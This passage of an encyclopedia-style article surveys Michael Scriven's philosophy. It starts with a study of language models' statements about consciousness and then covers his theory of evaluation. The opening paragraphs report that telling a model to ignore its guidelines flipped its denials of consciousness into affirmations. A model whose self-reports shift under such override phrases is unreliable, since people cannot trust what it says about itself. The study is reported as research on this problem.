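In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced such statements in two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo 2. Šekrst gave the same forty test items to 66 versions of the models saved during their main training, and to three later versions of OLMo 2 trained further as an assistant. Šekrst collected about 90,000 responses and counted the relevant phrases in four bodies of training text. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens (pieces of words) of Pythia's training text, but it occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the sample dialogues used to make OLMo 2 an assistant. Asked plainly whether it was conscious, the finished assistant said no in 23 of 25 answers. When instructed to ignore its guidelines, it said yes in 19 of 25. Šekrst concluded that neither the denials nor the affirmations are evidence about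 consciousness, since training explains the wording of both and nothing shows that either depends on an inner state. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the result may not hold for leading assistants, which are far larger and trained differently. Šekrst also grants that explaining the form of a sentence does not prove that no inner state contributed to it.

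OLMo 2 was not a truthful robot in Scriven's sense, because nobody had trained it to report its own states correctly. Its answers show how a machine responds to his question when it has learned to talk about consciousness without that training. The same study suggests making his test stricter by asking the question in many different ways. If a robot's "Yes" depends on its state, a change of wording should not turn it into "No". Likewise, when robots answer "No" before the first one qualifies, their denials count against them only if those answers depend on their states. Scriven was right that a machine's testimony is more credible when it is not allowed to deceive, but his test leaves the hardest part of the problem to the robot's engineers.

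### Later writing on computers

Scriven is not known to have published a third paper on machine minds, and his 1965 paper on unpredictability mentions computers only in passing. The postscript and the addendum date from his years at Indiana. Harris's account of him ends in 1960, and Douglas Long's ends with the 1963 addendum.

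## Why did Scriven turn to evaluation, and what did he add to it?

By the time he helped to start the Social Science Education Consortium in 1963, Scriven was working on how to tell whether teaching is any good, a more practical question than whether robots have minds. In interviews that Arizona State University summarised, he began his account with the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957. The American government responded by spending far more on education, especially mathematics and science, while social studies lost some ground. Scriven was teaching critical thinking, which he saw as an extension of logic and ethics. He looked for research on how to evaluate teaching and found "nothing good".

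Glass recalls that what educators called evaluation involved little more than behavioural objectives and paper-and-pencil tests. Evaluators wrote down a programme's goals, turned them into behaviour that a test could measure, and called the programme a success if the participants passed. Scriven thought social scientists had settled for this because they believed science did not allow them to judge whether anything was good. In 1966 the consortium published his attack on that belief, "Value Claims in the Social Sciences".

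### The value-free doctrine

The value-free doctrine is the view that science, including social science, cannot establish value judgements. Scriven traced it to the sociologist Max Weber. He blamed it for keeping most social scientists away from serious social problems for much of the twentieth century, since anyone who works on a problem has to judge the proposed solutions. The usual argument for the doctrine goes back to David Hume:

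1. Science establishes only facts.
2. No conclusion about value follows from facts alone.
3. Therefore science cannot establish a conclusion about value.

Scriven rejected both premises in *The Unruly Logic of Evaluation*. He challenged the second with an example from the philosopher John Searle. If Jones promised to repay Smith, it follows that Jones ought to repay him, because promises create obligations by definition. He challenged the first by pointing out that scientists constantly make value judgements about data, instruments, experimental designs, theories and one another's papers. Astronomy differs from astrology mainly in the quality of its data and reasoning, so we cannot tell the two apart without evaluating them. Psychologists had been among the doctrine's leading supporters, yet Scriven (2001), in *Evaluation*, found that their own association's publication manual contained seven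 criteria for judging a paper's content.

The example of the promise is the weaker argument. Someone who doubts that promises bind us can accept every fact about what Jones said and still deny that he ought to pay, so the value seems to come from the definition. The argument from scientific practice is harder to rebut. Some defenders of the doctrine replied that it was meant to exclude only moral and political values. Scriven answered that the arguments for it apply to values of every kind, and that where a political value is irrelevant, scientists can already exclude it on that ground. He also rejected the argument of 1960s radicals that science could not be value-free because scientists' values affect which careers they choose. He said nobody had ever denied that values affect this choice. The dispute was about whether scientists could justify a value judgement as a conclusion.

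Scriven's reply defeats the general argument, but it leaves a difficulty about schools. Parents, teachers and taxpayers may disagree about what a school is for, whereas astronomers largely agree on what good data are for. "The Methodology of Evaluation" (published in German as *Die Methodologie der Evaluation*, Scriven, 1972) addresses this by distinguishing three kinds of value judgement. Some only express taste, and a psychologist can check whether a person really has the taste. Others concern how well something meets agreed criteria, such as which dictionary is best for a reader with scientific interests, and these are right or wrong. In the third kind, people dispute the criteria themselves. Scriven advised examining the reasons on each side, and he thought that most public argument about ethics starts from a shared commitment to equal rights. That commitment rules out some school policies,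 but it does not settle how a school should divide the week between history and algebra.

### Formative and summative evaluation

Much of Scriven's "The Methodology of Evaluation" (1967) is a reply to the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach, who had argued in 1963 that evaluators do more good by improving a course "while it is still fluid" than by appraising one already on the market. According to *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation* (Clinton and Hattie, 2024), Cronbach later added that evaluators should not decide on their own whether a programme is worthwhile.

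Scriven began by separating the goal of evaluation from its roles. The goal is always to find out how good something is, whether it is better than the alternatives and whether it is worth its cost. The method is basically the same for a coffee machine, the plans of a house or a curriculum. The roles are the uses people make of the answer, such as training teachers, revising a course, choosing a textbook or supporting a tax increase. Scriven thought educators had confused the two partly out of kindness. They talked about evaluation's constructive role to avoid alarming teachers, and neglected to ask whether the courses were any good.

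He named two of the roles. Formative evaluation aims to improve something while people are still developing it. Summative evaluation judges the finished thing for those who must decide whether to adopt, fund or keep it. One of Scriven's examples is a course meant to teach pupils the difference between prejudice and political commitment. While the team is writing it, an evaluator asks whether pupils learn the difference and whether the lessons take too much time. If a trial class comes away thinking that any strong opinion is a prejudice, the team rewrites the unit and tries it again. This is formative evaluation, and the results stay within the project.

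When the course is finished, school officials must decide whether it is enough better than its competitors to justify the cost of adopting it. In summative evaluation, an evaluator compares the courses and reports to these officials. The evaluator may well use the same test as before. Robert Stake, who edited the series in which Scriven's paper appeared, said that when the cook tastes the soup, that is formative, and when the guests taste it, that is summative.

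Scriven replied to Cronbach that final verdicts matter too. If an expensive textbook is no better than a cheaper one, schools can save money. His best counterexample was a set of American primary-school readers from the late 1950s that were successful but racist. Only a negative summative evaluation got them out of the schools. Cronbach could still be right that most evaluators do more good early on, when a single correction helps every later pupil. But early evaluation would not help a school choosing between finished books, and Scriven concluded that a project needs both early and final evaluation.

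Scriven also wanted different people to do the formative and summative evaluations. Evaluators who join a project come to share its aims and lose their independence, while a very critical evaluator can ruin the work of a productive team. One solution was for the project's director to send the materials to an evaluator who never met the writers. The director could then pass on the serious criticisms at once and save the rest for the next full revision. Scriven did not mean formative evaluation to be gentle or casual, and he later wrote that it should give the staff an "early-warning summative", an honest forecast of the final verdict.

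The two terms spread quickly, but their meaning changed. In 1971 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom and his colleagues applied them to classroom tests, and teachers now commonly speak of formative and summative assessments. Clinton and Hattie report that this dismayed Scriven, because people can use any test for either purpose. New Zealand was developing a national system of school tests while he was at Auckland, and both the government and teachers' groups wanted to call it "formative assessment". Scriven helped argue against the label. Teachers at first used the tests more for summative purposes.

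### The logic of evaluation

Cronbach's view was not Scriven's only target in the paper. He also attacked the habit of judging a course by its own goals. An American history course that aims only to make pupils memorise names and dates is not a good course, even if they memorise them all. An evaluator therefore needs some other standard. Scriven's general procedure, which he worked out over several decades, has four steps:

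1. Choose the criteria, meaning the features that make something of this kind good. A good apple has no worms or bruises, though neither is part of the definition of an apple.
2. Set standards, which say how well the thing must do on each criterion.
3. Measure how well it does.
4. Combine the results into an overall verdict.

Social scientists already knew how to do the third step. For the first two, Scriven's *The Nature of Evaluation Part I* (1999) listed eight sources of values, including the law, professional standards, ethics and studies of people's needs. He called the last step the synthesis problem, and in the Harvard Family Research Project's *Ask the Expert* he said the ability to solve it was probably the key cognitive skill in evaluation.

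The methodology paper describes evaluation as combining data with a weighted set of scales. But Scriven came to distrust the obvious way to do this, which is to multiply each criterion's score by its weight and add up the results. In an invented example of the problem, two products are scored from 0 to 10 on safety, which has a weight of 5, and on five minor features, which have a weight of 1 each.

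| Criterion | Weight | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Each of five minor features | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 50 | 45 |

Product A wins, although it is completely unsafe. Giving safety a weight of 6 would reverse the result, but only for this list of features. With *k* minor features and a weight of *w* on safety, A scores 10*k* and B scores 8*w* + *k*, so A wins whenever 9*k* is greater than 8*w*. A long enough list of trivial features will therefore outweigh safety, whatever its weight. With the original weight of 5 and only four minor features, B would have won by 44 to 40, so the winner depends on how many minor features the evaluator happens to list.

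Scriven's remedy was to add "bars", minimum scores on individual criteria. Anything that falls below a bar is eliminated, however well it scores elsewhere. A bar at 5 on safety eliminates product A before anyone adds up the scores. His *Key Evaluation Checklist* tells evaluators to mark their values with "stars and bars", where the stars are the weights. He also allowed an overall bar, to exclude candidates who narrowly pass every separate minimum but are still not good enough, and a rare high bar that admits a candidate outright. He called the high bar the "Einstein bar", because a university with the chance to hire Einstein would not ask about his teaching. In 2000 he and Davidson gave a talk, described on BetterEvaluation's *The Synthesis Problem*, that presented the numerical method alongside a qualitative one.

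Bars prevent the worst mistakes, but someone still has to set their height, and a small difference near a bar can decide the result. Scriven warned that evaluators must apply bars very carefully, and in his Harvard Family Research Project interview he admitted that knowing how to set standards was a skill "still not well developed anywhere". Ernest House, another early evaluation theorist, drew a different lesson from such difficulties. According to Patton (2018) in *A Historical Perspective on the Evolution of Evaluative Thinking*, House argued in 1977 that evaluators persuade particular audiences and cannot expect to prove their conclusions. Scriven believed that a careful evaluator could discover a thing's real value. He is convincing about the unsafe product, since almost any buyer would accept a bar on safety. House's view fits better where reasonable people would set the bars at different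 heights.

### Goal-free evaluation

In his 1972 article "Prose and Cons About Goal-Free Evaluation", Scriven proposed that evaluators not be told a programme's goals. An evaluator who starts from a list of goals is likely to look for the effects it names. Programmes often have unintended effects as well, and Scriven thought that one of these could reverse an evaluator's verdict.

He had a model in *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products. According to Youker (2024), in *Scriven's Goal-Free Evaluation*, Scriven had noticed that its testers do not ask manufacturers what they were trying to achieve. Several evaluators remembered that their colleagues greeted his proposal with "stunned disbelief". Youker, who studied under Scriven at Western Michigan, has set out principles for the method. With Scriven's own standard of needs added, the work goes as follows:

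1. Someone else keeps the programme's stated goals from the evaluator.
2. The evaluator decides which effects are worth examining and finds out what happened, without referring to the goals.
3. The evaluator works out which of these changes the programme caused.
4. The evaluator compares the effects, good and bad, with the needs of the people affected.

One objection to goal-free evaluation is that it only replaces the programme's goals with the evaluator's. Somebody has to decide which effects are good, and the staff at least had to defend their goals to the programme's funders. Scriven answered that the standard comes from the needs of the people affected, just as a product tester judges a car by what drivers need. This is a good answer when the needs are plain, as when a clinic's patients need treatment for an infection. It is less complete when people disagree about what pupils or prisoners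 need, because the evaluator then has to take a side. Even then, the evaluator must give evidence of a need, which a private preference would not require.

Scriven gave an example of judging by needs in his Harvard Family Research Project interview, though he did not call the evaluation goal-free. A community foundation had asked him to examine its programme for training young people as leaders. He found no evident need for the training, no basis in theory for the method, and no data from three years' work showing that it had any effect. He was inclined to recommend closing the programme, but it survived because the trustees were unpaid and each could in effect keep one favourite project without debate. Scriven accepted this as politics, since he thought evaluators should say what works and leave policy analysts to say what to do next.

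Youker defends goal-free evaluation but drops the study of needs, which he and the political scientist Evert Vedung consider unnecessary. Youker's first goal-free evaluation, which Scriven supervised in 2005, left it out. This saves time but brings back the objection, because Youker still asks evaluators to decide whether effects are positive or negative, and without needs it is unclear what they should judge by.

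Youker admits that most evaluators treat goal-free evaluation as rhetoric, or as a reminder to set better goals. He replies that people already use it, sometimes because they have no choice. In 2005 anonymous donors offered to pay for college for graduates of Kalamazoo's public schools and refused to state their goals publicly, so anyone who studies the scheme has to work without knowing them. Other evaluators, especially in international development, know the goals or could learn them but do not focus on them. Youker calls their work "goal-dismissive" and suspects that it is now the most common kind. He also thinks it is closer to the original model, since product testers ignore manufacturers' aims but do not try to avoid hearing about them. If he is right, Scriven's broader point about looking for all effects has had more influence than his idea that evaluators should avoid learning the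 goals.

### How close should an evaluator get?

Keeping the goals secret was one way to protect an evaluator's independence. Scriven also believed that evaluators should not get too close to the people in a programme, in case this biased them. David Fetterman disagreed, because he thought evaluators had to get close to people to understand how they think and act. In *The Passing of a Giant and a Critical Friend* (2024), Fetterman recalls arguing with Scriven about this at a conference party until they noticed that everyone else had gone. In empowerment evaluation, the approach Fetterman developed, staff and community members evaluate their own programme, and a trained evaluator guides them as a "critical friend".

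Scriven at first said that empowerment evaluation was not evaluation, or was amateurish at best. But he had also written that a programme is "incompetently staffed" if its staff cannot evaluate their own work reasonably well. Fetterman once read that sentence to a conference audience before revealing who had written it, and Scriven put his head down on the table. On a later panel, Scriven conceded that empowerment evaluation was a form of evaluation. Michael Patton, another panellist, warned Fetterman afterwards that Scriven had not said it was *good* evaluation.

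The distinction between formative and summative evaluation settles part of this dispute. Staff who evaluate themselves can learn a lot about what to improve, while a funder deciding whether to renew a grant has reason to want an outsider's opinion. Fetterman would not fully accept that division. Speaking from experience, he thinks insiders are more critical than outsiders because they want their programme to work, whereas Scriven had observed in the 1960s that course developers were often too enthusiastic about their own projects.

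### Metaevaluation

An independent evaluator can also be wrong, so somebody should evaluate the evaluation. Scriven coined the word "metaevaluation" for this. A metaevaluator might ask whether the criteria were the right ones, whether the data support the findings, and whether the evaluator missed a side effect. Scriven thought that evaluators who judge everybody else should, for consistency, accept being judged themselves. He also urged Fetterman to replace the critical friend with a "critical enemy", but Fetterman declined because he thought an enemy would not want to help.

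It is hard to say how common metaevaluation became. In his Harvard Family Research Project interview, from around the turn of the century, Scriven complained that evaluators had "virtually overlooked" it, but in 2001 he called it "quite a strong sub-discipline".

Scriven's word "metaevaluation" unexpectedly led to the statistical term "meta-analysis". Glass was analysing the results of other people's analyses when he thought of Scriven's word and called his own work "meta-analysis". Researchers in medicine and the social sciences now use that name for statistically combining the results of many studies. Glass borrowed only the form of the word, not the method, because a meta-analyst mainly wants to know what the studies jointly show, while a metaevaluator wants to know how good an evaluation is. Late in Scriven's life, Glass wrote to him and credited him with the term.

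### Evaluation as a transdiscipline

Scriven's largest claim was that evaluation is a transdiscipline, a subject like logic or statistics that is both a discipline in its own right and a tool for other disciplines. Physicists, for example, have to evaluate theories, instruments, students and funding requests. They learn to do this during their training, but not as a subject with its own logic. Scriven had been moving towards this view since at least 1968, when he titled a report *Evaluation as a Main Aim of Science*.

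In 2001 Scriven gave three reasons for calling evaluation a discipline. First, it has its own subject matter, which is merit, worth and significance. Second, it has its own concepts, such as the difference between ranking and grading. Ranking candidates shows which one is best, but only grading shows whether the best one is any good. Third, people who study evaluation can find mistakes in other fields. His example was that schools were judging teachers by characteristics that merely tend to go with good teaching, which is unfair to good teachers who lack them.

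William Fear, a consultant who debated with Scriven for years, agrees in *Neither to Praise nor to Bury* (2024) that evaluation runs through every discipline. But he doubts that something found everywhere can also be a separate discipline. He could never work out how Scriven held both views, and he ends the essay "sitting on the fence".

The two views are compatible, because both hold for statistics. Biologists and psychologists use it constantly, and universities still have departments for it. It is less clear whether evaluation has enough general theory to support a department. Statisticians can prove theorems that hold for both crops and clinical trials. Scriven's distinctions and bars also apply very widely, but much of what a good evaluator of clinics knows is specific to clinics. Scriven acknowledged that specialist knowledge is usually necessary, but replied that evaluators can still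 use the general logic to catch errors that specialists miss. The teacher example supports him, though evaluation would need many more such cases to match statistics.
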